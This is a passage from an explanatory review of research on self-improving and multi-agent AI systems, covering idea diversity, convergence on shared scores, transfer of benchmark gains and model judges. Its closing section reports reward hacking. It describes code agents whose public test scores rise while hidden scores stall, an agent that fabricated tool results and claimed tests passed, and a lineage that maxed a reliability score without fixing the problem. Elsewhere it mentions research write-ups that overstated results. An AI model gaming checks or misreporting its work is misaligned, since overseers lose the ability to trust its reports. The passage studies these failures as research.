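The rewards, though, come from the agents' own verdicts, which are often mistaken, so training could favour solutions that are easy to defend over correct ones. The verdicts also change as the agents learn. Evaluators may approve an approach early on, then reject it once they get better at finding its weaknesses. This might slow the narrowing or just shift it toward other approaches.

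In the published CoMAS scores, taking a vote among several of an agent's answers beat a single answer by an average of 2.7 points before training and 3.2 after. Voting would not help if each agent always gave the same answer to a question, so the agents' final answers had evidently not become identical, but the figures are too coarse to rule out a smaller loss of variety. A direct test would compare the agents' pass@k before and after training, using a few hundred answers per question. For open-ended questions, it would also have to count how many different good answers they gave.

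These experiments give no direct evidence about AFlow or the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose models keep the same weights throughout a search. Given the same input, the models' outputs are as varied after the search as before it. The
complete system's outputs can still become less varied, for example if the search adds a step that votes among several answers and returns only the winner. Earlier training may also have limited the range of changes the models propose, but that limit is present from the first round, so selecting on a score during the search did not cause it.

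## Whether working together widens or narrows what agents explore

Even if each agent gives a narrow range of answers, a group might produce a wider range, because its members could start from different ideas and challenge one another's assumptions. But the agents are often copies of one model with different instructions, and they read each other's work, which could make their ideas more alike. Testing this requires open-ended tasks and a way to measure how many different ideas a group produces.

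### Counting distinct ideas

Ecologists have a similar problem when they describe how varied a population is. A forest with ten species is hardly more varied than a forest with one if a single species makes up 99% of its trees. Ecologists therefore calculate an effective number of species, the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy as the actual population. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extended this idea to items that can be partly alike.

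Their method fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of items, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. It then finds the eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n of K/n, which describe how the collection spreads over independent directions and always add up to 1. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

For two items with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

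| Similarity of the two items | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Two research proposals with a similarity of 0.8 therefore count as about 1.4 ideas. The score doesn't measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a separate quality measure. The score also depends on how the user measures similarity.

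### What groups of agents propose

For *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in AI research. In most of their experiments, three agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds, and then one of them wrote a proposal based on the discussion. They ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting, which produced 1,000 proposals per setting. To measure similarity, they converted each proposal into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings.

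Five PhD students in AI also compared pairs of proposal sets and chose the more diverse one, without knowing which groups had written them. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases. It is therefore a good guide to which of two sets is more varied, but not a literal count of ideas. Even the most varied set, with 1,000 proposals on 20 topics, scored only about 8, because the embeddings of any two AI research proposals are fairly similar.

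The main comparison varied the agents' personas. DeepSeek-V3 also judged 60 proposals from each setting on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Group | Vendi score, all topics | Quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year PhD students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and first-year researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
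| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The student personas produced the most varied proposals and the interdisciplinary experts the least varied. The small differences in quality are hard to interpret, because the same model wrote and judged the proposals and no human checked the scores. The judge rated the experts' proposals as the most novel, although they were the most repetitive as a set. A judge that scores one proposal at a time can't detect that many others contain the same idea, and a self-improving system that scores each output separately has the same problem.

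The experts repeated themselves because their prompts always specified an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic. On neuroscience, their titles kept combining multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical uses, while the students' titles ranged from memory replay in the hippocampus to alternatives to the standard way of training neural networks. Across all topics, "clinical" and "biological" were among the ten most common words in the experts' titles.

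Steering every topic towards biology and medicine also makes the 20 topics resemble one another, which lowers a score calculated over all of them. Within single topics, the students averaged 2.76 and the experts 2.20, a lead of about 25% for the students, compared with 74% when the topics are pooled.

Seniority alone does not seem to narrow a discussion. When Chen and colleagues put senior and junior personas into the same discussion among equals, the senior ones were slightly more varied, at 3.02 against 2.89 within topics. The researchers conclude that expertise narrows a discussion only when combined with a hierarchy or fixed roles.

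Their transcripts show how this can happen. In about 61% of sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on...", while open disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. In one neuroscience session, the leader assigned one collaborator to neuroimaging and the other to its limitations. Neither suggested another direction, and the final proposal was about neuroimaging. Collaborators deferred partly because the prompt told them to follow the leader's assignments.

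The effect of having a leader is less clear from the scores. Over all topics together, groups with a leader came second, ahead of groups without distinct roles. Within topics, leaderless groups scored 3.39 and 3.45 in runs at two other temperature settings, while groups with a leader scored 2.79 at both. But another comparison in the paper implies a score of only about 1.66 for leaderless groups. A leader probably narrows the discussion of a given topic, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

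### More agents, and agents kept apart

The variety of the proposals hardly changed as groups grew from three agents to seven. The within-topic Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but multiplying by the number of agents gives totals of about 3.1 and 3.3.

The falling ratio that Chen and colleagues describe as a loss of efficiency is more fairly read as a sign that four extra agents added almost no variety but did not reduce it. Each session produces one proposal however many agents take part, and the score always covers 50 proposals per topic, so there was no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the group.

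Keeping the agents apart for part of the discussion seemed more promising. Chen and colleagues borrowed one method, the nominal group technique, from research on human brainstorming. Each agent writes down its ideas before reading anyone else's, so it can't adopt the first speaker's framing. Groups that used this method started with the most varied ideas.

Another method splits the agents into small random subgroups that change every round. Each agent sees only what members of its own subgroups have written, so different lines of thought can develop before they mix. Variety in these groups recovered midway through the discussion. In the later stages, they maintained the highest share of critical contributions, based on a model's rating of each contribution.

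However, early variety did not always carry over into the final proposals. The table gives within-topic scores for groups whose agents first wrote alone and for groups whose agents all read the full discussion from the start.

| Model and personas | Writing alone first | Full discussion visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year students | 2.20 | 2.24 |
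| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary experts | 2.53 | 2.82 |

Writing alone first beat GPT-5.1's standard discussion, which scored only 1.66. But the fully visible discussion did better still, and with senior personas it led on all 20 topics. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that dense communication speeds up convergence. The scoring method may explain the result, because it compares proposals from different sessions. Agents who quickly agree on an unusual idea in one session add as much variety as agents who argue to the end. Agreement within sessions lowers the score only if separate sessions settle on the same ideas.

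None of these agents were being optimised. Their weights stayed fixed, and no score determined which proposals survived. Some prompts asked the writer to refine its proposal once or twice with a quality-checking tool, but nothing carried over to the next session. Changing how the agents interacted still changed how varied their proposals were, so interaction alone can cause convergence. The main experiments compare different kinds of group, so they are weaker evidence on whether a group does worse than agents that never talk to each other.

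Chen and colleagues also tried mixing models. A group of student personas running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40 within topics, compared with 2.76 for three copies of DeepSeek-V3, and scored higher on 19 of 20 topics. This gain of 0.64 is nearly three times the gain from adding four more copies of one model. It is consistent with CoMAS, where a mixed pair of models mostly learned more than two copies of one. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the final proposal in the mixed group, so the extra variety probably came through the discussion. Testing groups of only GPT-4o or only Claude agents would show whether the mixture itself helps or whether one of those models produces more varied ideas.

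### Agents that share a leaderboard

Agents can also influence each other without talking. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 machine-learning experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed the experiments over 27 days. Before proposing new experiments, each agent read a shared leaderboard of the best results, a summary of recent attempts and a log of failures.

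Each experiment combined choices such as which pretrained model (the backbone) should process the video, how to combine information over time, and how to train. There were 108,000 possible combinations, not counting continuous settings. Li measured the breadth of the search by the Shannon entropy of the combinations tried so far. It was about 2.8 after roughly 400 experiments, fell to 0.8 after 800 and rose to 3.8 after 1,800. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to 16, 2 and 45 equally common combinations.

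Li attributes the fall to the leaderboard, which drew the agents towards a video model called V-JEPA 2. Li credits the later rise to diversity budgets. These were instructions in the prompts that periodically forced the agents to explore other options.

Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the two agents directly. It is 0 if they choose combinations in the same proportions and about 0.69 if their choices never overlap. It rose to 0.48 when the second agent became active, then fell to about 0.13 as both settled on V-JEPA 2. The agents ran on different companies' models and did not discuss their work, so the shared results are a natural explanation for their convergence.

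For 78% of the experiments, the logs do not reliably identify which agent designed them. The comparison between agents therefore rests on only about a fifth of the experiments, which weakens the evidence. Li checked that this fifth used the different methods of combining information over time in typical proportions, but that check does not cover the choice of backbone, where the agents mainly converged.

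The second agent could have broadened the search even without diversity budgets, because it brought a new model with different habits. The divergence was zero for the first 1,500 ideas, perhaps partly because only one agent was active. If both measures count experiments in the same way, the fall in entropy at 800 may have involved a single agent, and the rise at 1,800 came soon after the second one joined. There was no run without the budgets for comparison. For most of the campaign, software bugs also made the leaderboard scores unreliable.

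The agents appear to have made a good choice in converging on V-JEPA 2. All of the 100 best experiments used it, and so did the top results when Li tried 172 combinations at random. A good search should narrow when there is one clear goal and one clearly better option, much as CORAL's four agents all finished on the same record score. However, the agents that converged on V-JEPA 2 tried only 2.4% of the possible combinations, so they may have missed a better one.

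Some developers try to prevent this convergence from the start. Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an alignment problem, with a shared forum and a common score. It gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas. Claw Times, a secondhand source, reports that a team whose members all received the same prompt converged faster and did worse.

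Forced variety may also help a search for better teams. *ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) used a score to search over designs for a group of agents handling bank requests. The search stalled at a 55% pass rate with a manager directing four specialists. When later rounds had to use a substantially different structure, the pass rate reached 70%, though a second run peaked at 65%. The search used batches of 20 tasks, so the rise from 55% to 70% could be as few as three tasks. The later rounds also reused banking knowledge from the earlier ones, which may account for part of the gain.

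### Evolving images with no target

If a shared score were the main cause of convergence, removing it should restore variety. The closest test so far recreates Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images together from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network generated each image. Users picked the images they liked, the site produced mutated copies, and users could build on images that others had published. Faces, animals and vehicles emerged without anyone setting them as targets, and Stanley used the site as a central example in his argument against fixed objectives.

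Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the human users with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can read images as well as text. A session has three stages:

1. **Choosing a start.** The agent sees 100 images from the shared archive and either builds on one of them or starts from random images.
2. **Evolving.** It selects one or more parents from 15 images, receives a new set of mutated offspring, and repeats this for 20 generations.
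3. **Publishing.** It picks one image for the archive and gives it a title.

Earle and colleagues repeated every setting six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. There was no target image, but some scoring remained. They prompted agents to evolve images resembling familiar objects and had other copies of the model rate published images from 1 to 5. Of the 100 images an agent saw at the start, 40 were chosen based on their ratings.

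The table compares the archives on three measures. Recall reflects how well an archive depicts 1,824 common objects. The two coverage measures reflect how widely the images spread, one in appearance and the other in the meaning of their model-written captions.

| Who chose the images | Recall | Visual coverage | Coverage of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Agents, no added personality | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
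| Agents, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Agents, 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| Agents, 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| Agents, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Fully random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Without added personalities, the agents made more recognisable images than random choice did, but the range of images they explored was hardly any wider. They often published dozens of small variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. They also kept building on the same few images. In one line of descent, human users went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, whereas the agents reached a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, writes in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* that the agents noticed interesting patterns but tended to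 become trapped in them.

Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushroom shapes. More memory did not reliably help either. Agents that could see ten earlier steps explored less than agents that could see only one, and in several runs they filled the archive with near-identical soda cans.

Earle and colleagues tried to vary the agents by having a language model write 1,000 personality traits, such as a love of fractals or a short attention span, and adding one at random to each session's prompt. Ten personalities did not help. Each tended to occupy its own part of the archive, and one that was looking for the red of terracotta clay published a series of almost identical red squares.

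With 100 or 1,000 personalities, coverage came close to the human level. Earle and colleagues suggest that with so many personalities, an agent is less likely to find its own kind of image in the archive sample and has to start from something unfamiliar. But making a quarter of the selection steps random also raised both kinds of coverage, so some of the benefit may come from interrupting the model's habits in any way.

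The score of 0.734 for 1,000 personalities does not mean the agents matched human creativity. Between 10% and 20% of their archive was noisy grey patterns that rarely appeared in other settings. A model may give such patterns very different captions, which would raise the coverage of meaning without adding meaningful images. Novelty search has a similar problem, since it can easily produce differences that nobody wants.

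The agents in the experiment converged without a target, as did the agent that Nachkov and colleagues let choose its own tasks. The experiment can't show how much a target would have added to the convergence, because no group of agents pursued one under otherwise identical conditions.

### Separating the causes

The three main studies differ in what their agents had in common.

| Study | Shared score | Base models | What the agents saw of each other's work |
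|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | None | Usually one | The discussion |
| Machine-learning experiments | Detection accuracy | Two | Leaderboard and recent attempts |
| Picbreeder | Ratings from other agents | One | Published images |

A shared base model is probably the most general cause of narrow exploration, because it gives agents the same preferences before they exchange anything. Mixing different models increased the variety of research proposals far more than adding copies of the same model did, and the Picbreeder agents kept returning to the same forms even though they had no target. Different prompts can offset some of this narrowing, but two of the clearest attempts, the ten Picbreeder personalities and the interdisciplinary experts, failed to add variety.

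The dashcam experiments suggest that a shared score can make even different models converge. This is useful when the score identifies the best option and only one answer is needed. When a goal has several good answers, convergence would concentrate effort on whichever one scored highest first.

Discussion has a less predictable effect. A leader's framing can limit what the other agents propose, and reading others' ideas early can anchor a group to those ideas. Yet fully visible discussions sometimes produced more varied proposals than discussions that began with private writing. Agents from different companies also seem to have broadened one another's ideas.

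Dropping the metric, as the critics propose, would therefore leave the other two causes of convergence in place. Standard CoMAS has all three causes, and the version that pairs two different models changes only one of them.

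## Whether gains on a score carry over to goals that are hard to score

Defenders of metrics expect an agent that improves on a benchmark to also get better at work that has no score, such as research or a loosely described job, because they think the search finds generally better designs. Critics expect most of the gains to disappear on such work because they think the search finds only what the benchmark rewards.

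Gains on one benchmark often carry over to others. They did for the DGM's SWE-bench agent and for the procedures that evolved in *Hyperagents*, but hardly for the DGM's Polyglot agent. *The Trinity* (2026) reports a broader test with agents that handle images as well as text. Over four rounds of self-improvement, their average score rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on the 28 benchmarks that supplied feedback, and from 42.1 to 64.1 on 16 that did not. About two thirds of the gain therefore carried over. The share was similar in the first round (63%) and the next three (68%), so the later rounds do not seem to have fitted the agents more closely to the benchmarks that supplied feedback. But the other 16 benchmarks are scored too, so these results provide little evidence about goals that have no score.

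### When lessons from one task mislead the next

Some self-improving agents keep their weights and code fixed and learn from notes. After each task, a model writes down what seemed to work, and the agent reads these notes during later tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task.

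Earlier experiments usually gave agents the tasks in the benchmark's own order. In WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites, that order runs roughly from easy to hard. An agent without notes passes about 75% of the early tasks and under 40% of the tasks after about the 150th. Ye and colleagues ran each method three times in this order and then shuffled the tasks.

| Benchmark and order | No notes | AWM | ReasoningBank |
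|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, original order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, one shuffled order | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| VisualWebArena, original order | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA (business software), original order | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena is not statistically significant. When the tasks were shuffled, it lost an average of 4.5 points over two orders, so the agent would have done better without notes. Real users do not sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled results are more relevant.

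Learning from notes also increased the spread between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's map tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 2.8 points without notes and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. An accident early in a run can influence everything the agent does later. For example, when the map website failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate occasionally passed, so the agent saved the trick and used it again. The earlier the trick entered the notes, the more often the agent relied on it.

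This is metric convergence on a small scale, and it happened even though Ye and colleagues supplied the true pass-or-fail result after every task. That result was not enough, because it did not show why an attempt had passed or whether the method would work again. Notes also recommended programming interfaces that the agent could not use, because nobody had told the model writing the notes that the agent could only use a browser.

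Ye and colleagues then gave that model the marking criteria, error messages from the websites and clearer instructions. In the shuffled order shown in the table, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score of the agent without notes. They calculate that the changes recovered 31% of the loss across the shuffled orders, and they don't explain the rest.

A pass rate also may not show whether an agent has learned anything. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared agent frameworks with success rates between 85% and 96.7%. GenericAgent's token use fell by about 68% when it repeated a task. OpenClaw's token use barely fell, and it rose when unrelated tasks came in between. A search that selected on success alone would treat the two as nearly equal. However, an agent could use fewer tokens on a repeated task because it has memorised that task, so the drop is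 weak evidence of learning that carries over.

### The same searches under different scores

If some search methods are better in general, their ranking should be similar across benchmarks. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared AFlow, ADAS and the DGM on Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out jobs through a command line, and ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer the rule of a grid puzzle from a few examples. The paper has the same lead author as the AFlow paper, but its purpose is to introduce a newer system, AEvo.

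AEvo adds a meta-agent that reads the record of attempts, scores and failures. It never proposes a solution itself, but edits the procedure that generates the next batch, for instance by changing how the procedure selects a parent. Each search had 20 rounds, and the resulting agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | Terminal-Bench | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no search | 28.6 | 21.8 |
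| ADAS | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| DGM | 44.3 | 29.8 |
| AFlow | 44.3 | 31.8 |
| AEvo | 53.8 | 47.0 |

All the searches improved on the basic agent, but their ranking depended on the benchmark. ADAS came last among the searches on Terminal-Bench but second on ARC-AGI-2. In AFlow's experiments two years earlier, ADAS had done worse than a single direct call. A search method's success on one score is therefore a poor guide to its success on another, even when both are automatic.

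AFlow and the DGM tied on Terminal-Bench, which does not support the idea that a large archive is always an advantage. The tie is not decisive, because the DGM reached its best score in round 19 of 20 here and ran for 80 iterations in its original experiments. AEvo's lead is large, but it cost about three times as much per round as the other methods, so some of the lead may come from the extra spending.

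Zhang and colleagues also compared systems on three optimisation problems. One is to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Another is to find a non-negative function f that maximises

R(f) = ‖f∗f‖₂² / (‖f∗f‖₁ · ‖f∗f‖_∞)

where f∗f is the convolution of f with itself. The ratio would equal 1 only if f∗f were completely flat wherever it is not zero. The last problem is Anthropic's exercise in reducing processor cycles, which CORAL also attempted. Codex and Claude Code are ordinary coding agents, which Zhang and colleagues simply told to keep improving their solutions. The table gives the best of three runs, each limited to 100 rounds.

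| Method | Model | Circle packing | R(f) | Cycles (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 2.6359 | 0.9176 | 1,667 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6305 | 0.9438 | 1,615 |
| OpenEvolve | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6303 | 0.9186 | 2,411 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.4 | 2.6341 | 0.9118 | 2,464 |
| DGM-H | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6359 | 0.9245 | 7,086 |
| DGM-H | GPT-5.4 | 2.6359 | 0.9237 | 3,015 |
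| AEvo, guiding a coding agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.6359 | 0.9459 | 1,519 |
| AEvo, guiding a coding agent | GPT-5.4 | 2.6359 | 0.9398 | 1,138 |

DGM-H, the self-editing system from *Hyperagents*, did worst on the cycles problem, although its designers built it to work in any domain. Claude Code, run without an evolutionary procedure, beat both DGM-H and OpenEvolve on two of the three problems. Most methods reached the same value on circle packing, so that problem hardly distinguishes them.

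A program scores each solution to these tasks exactly, although Zhang and colleagues call the tasks open-ended. The results show that search guided by a score can make progress on hard problems, but they don't show what happens when the system has to define progress itself.

### Starting from a vague goal

Someone who wants to become a better physicist has to work out what to study and how to tell whether they have improved. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that puts agents in this position. An agent receives only a description of a capability. It can edit a scaffold or retrain a model's weights, but it has to find its own training data, write its own tests and decide when to run them. Wu and colleagues then evaluate the result on expert-written items that the agent can never access, 520 in total across six such goals.

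Agents usually completed the cycle of editing, training and testing. But gains from retraining were rare and unstable, and the best scaffold an agent produced scored below Qwen-Agent, which people engineered. Wu and colleagues report that agents often trained on data that did not match the goal and trusted tests that were too narrow. Improvements on those tests then did not carry over to the hidden evaluation, and further training sometimes erased earlier gains.

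The unsuitable data could mean that an agent misunderstood the goal, or understood it and chose badly. The narrow tests are a clearer case of a poor proxy. The erased gains may well have the same cause, because an agent that could tell its latest version was worse could go back to the previous one. Poor measurement therefore probably explains more of the shortfall than misunderstanding the goal does, although the failures overlap too much to separate neatly.

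Aspire supports part of the critics' argument, because agents improved on the measures they had chosen without getting better at what those measures were meant to represent. But it is not evidence against every fixed score. The agents might have done better with a score that represented the goal well, and Wu and colleagues themselves use a fixed set of items to judge whether an agent improved.

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026; not the group that built CORAL) compared vague and explicit goals more directly. Its agent runs on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and can change both its scaffold and its weights. In the runs below, each new version of the agent makes the next round of changes, for up to ten rounds of three hours each. A separate controller accepts any version that is valid and runs, whatever its score. The agent gets feedback from a benchmark only when the goal names that benchmark.

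| Goal given to the agent | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 |
| Improve in general | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 |
| Improve at reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |
| Improve at acting with tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 14.6 | 80.0 |
| Improve at knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 5.6 | 88.0 |
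| Improve on the named benchmark | not tested | 60.0 | 18.0 | 77.2 |

The last row combines three runs, one for each benchmark. On mathematics and Terminal-Bench, naming the benchmark and supplying its feedback gave better results than the matching broad goal, but only by two problems out of 30 and three tasks out of 89. On SimpleQA, the agent with feedback ended 10.8 points behind the agent that was only told to improve its knowledge, a difference of 54 questions out of 500. This is the largest gap in these comparisons, but with one run per setting, it could be due to chance.

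There were also unexpected gains and losses. The two highest mathematics scores came from agents that were trying to improve at something else, and the knowledge agent lost 12.2 points on science questions. Across the three runs with a broad goal, three of the eight scores outside the goal rose and five fell. No benchmark score decided which versions survived in these runs, so the losses show that changing a system to improve one ability can damage others even without selection on such a score.

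Some of the difficulty in Aspire probably comes from the research itself rather than from vague goals, since agents also leave much of the possible score unearned on research tasks with a clear measure of success. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 such AI research tasks, each with a working baseline. An agent's score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that it closes on a hidden test. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 points, or 71%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. A perfect result may be impossible on some tasks, so 29.7% may understate how much of the achievable improvement the model found.

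### Whether a model judge can stand in for a score

When a goal has no score, the obvious substitute is a model judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experts' judgement about research by asking them which proposal experts preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. This kind of judgement evidently does not improve automatically as models get better at other things.

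Whether 60% is good enough depends on how many proposed changes are improvements. Suppose a share q of the changes help, the rest do equal harm, and the judge is right with probability a. The judge then accepts more good changes than bad ones only if

a·q > (1 − a)(1 − q), which simplifies to a + q > 1

In AFlow's logged mathematics run, five of 18 changes raised the score, or about 28%. If the other 72% were all harmful, 100 proposals would give these results:

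| Judge's accuracy | Good changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 14 | 36 |
| 60% (best model on TASTE) | 17 | 29 |
| 77% (human estimate) | 22 | 17 |

A system that relied on the 60% judge would get worse on average, while one that relied on a human-level judge would slowly improve. Research proposals differ from workflow changes, so the example only illustrates how much the judge's accuracy matters when most changes fail.

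Taking a vote would help if the judge's mistakes were random. Thirteen independent verdicts, each with a 60% chance of being right, give a majority that is right about 77% of the time. But repeated verdicts from one model are not independent. If the model is consistently biased toward a certain style of proposal, the vote will reproduce that bias, and a search can learn to exploit it.

Model judges are more useful when they can gather evidence, as the evaluator in *Verify by Doing* did by inspecting finished work. A judge of a research proposal has no finished work to inspect, because no one has run the experiment yet.

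An agent may recognise success without learning a strategy it can use again. *S3Gym* tests agents that try out their own strategies and judge the results in seven text-based games. The agents could learn from their full history, from a summary of it or through further training. Improvement varied greatly from game to game and often did not transfer.

Models show the same weakness in judgement when they carry out complete research projects. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers had not been published.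 The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but in both studies the models had more trouble judging which ideas and conclusions were good than carrying out experiments.

### A narrow search or a poor signal

These weak results have two main explanations. The search may have narrowed and never produced a good enough design, as the critics would say, or it may have produced good designs that the system could not recognise. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) names feedback quality and independent validation among the field's central constraints, which fits the second explanation. *HarnessCompass* (2026) lists three separate limitations of automatic scaffold design: overfitting to the search tasks, insufficient feedback, and interference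 between parts that a system changes together. Interference might account for some of the losses in RSI-Env.

A narrowed search and an unreliable judge need different remedies. More variety helps the search, but it may not help a system with an unreliable judge, which would have more designs to choose wrongly from. Better feedback helps the judge choose, but only among designs that the agents have proposed.

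Existing experiments suggest both problems are real. AEvo improved results by changing the search without changing how results were scored. In one ARC-AGI-2 run, progress resumed after the meta-agent dropped outdated feedback and sampled more varied alternatives, but two later attempts to force the search away from familiar ideas made it worse. Ye and colleagues kept the learning method but improved the information it received, which recovered about a third of the loss. Neither study tested both kinds of change together.

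A simple check would be to save every design from a vague-goal run, including the discarded ones, and score them all on the hidden test afterwards. Let H be the score of a good human-made design, B the score of the best design the run ever produced, and C the score of the design it finally chose. Then

H − C = (H − B) + (B − C)

The first term measures the points lost because the search failed to find better designs, and the second measures the points lost because the system failed to choose the best design it found. In a hypothetical case where H is 30 and C is 20, a B of 28 would mean that eight of the ten missing points were lost to poor selection, while a B of 21 would mean that nine were lost in the search. Researchers would need to identify the best design on one set of hidden items and score it on another, so that luck does not inflate B.

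This check could still blame the search for some of the damage done by a poor signal, because the signal also determines which designs the system builds on. Separating the two properly requires four versions of the same system, with equal budgets:

| | Agent's own evaluation | Feedback from expert-written items |
|---|---|---|
| Always build on the best design so far | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Spread attempts across different designs | Version 3 | Version 4 |

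The final test would use different expert-written items. If poor feedback is the main problem, versions 2 and 4 should do much better than versions 1 and 3. If narrowing is the main problem, versions 3 and 4 should do better than versions 1 and 2. Variety might also help only when the feedback is good, in which case version 4 would do better than the other three. Each version would need several runs because results vary so much between runs. Five runs of each version, at RSI-Env's limit of 30 hours per run, would take up to 600 hours.

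RSI-Env comes closest to this design, but it changes the goal's wording and the feedback at the same time, and it does not compare ways of searching. Even the full experiment would use a hidden score as its final measure. Extending the result to goals that nobody can score would require experts to compare the finished work without knowing which version produced it.

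## Whether self-improving systems game the score and what variety does for safety

A system can converge on a metric without gaming it. If the score measures what its designers want, a search that settles on one design loses only variety. Reward hacking is possible only when a change can raise the score without advancing the designers' aim. Convergence and reward hacking often occur together because a score-driven search will settle on an exploit that outscores honest work.

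Repeated selection makes both more likely. If one proposed change in 100 contains an exploit that lets it outscore every design without one, the chance of finding at least one such change is about 10% after 10 proposals, 55% after 80 and 78% after 150. If the search always builds on its highest-scoring version, every later version will inherit the exploit.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured how the gap between public and hidden test scores grows. Agents optimised code against a public set of tests, while the researchers kept a second set hidden. The public score rose but the hidden one did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up graphics-processor programs and 46.8% of attempts on algorithm problems. The share of such cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These cases also include ordinary overfitting and lucky scores, so the figures probably overstate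 how often agents exploited a flaw in the tests.

### Putting reliability into the score

Zhang and colleagues met the problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) to make agents more reliable. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its supposed result as plain text without running the tool. It might report that all tests had passed when it had run none. They ran the DGM on this problem for 150 iterations, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to 1 point on a task if a checking program found no made-up tool use in its log, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every model call. The second condition matters because an agent could otherwise score well by avoiding tools altogether. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

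Agent 96 scored 1.67 and reduced the problem somewhat. Its ancestors first became better at detecting made-up calls, then tried several ways of dealing with them. Agent 114 reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it did not solve the problem. This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and it happened more often when the functions were visible.

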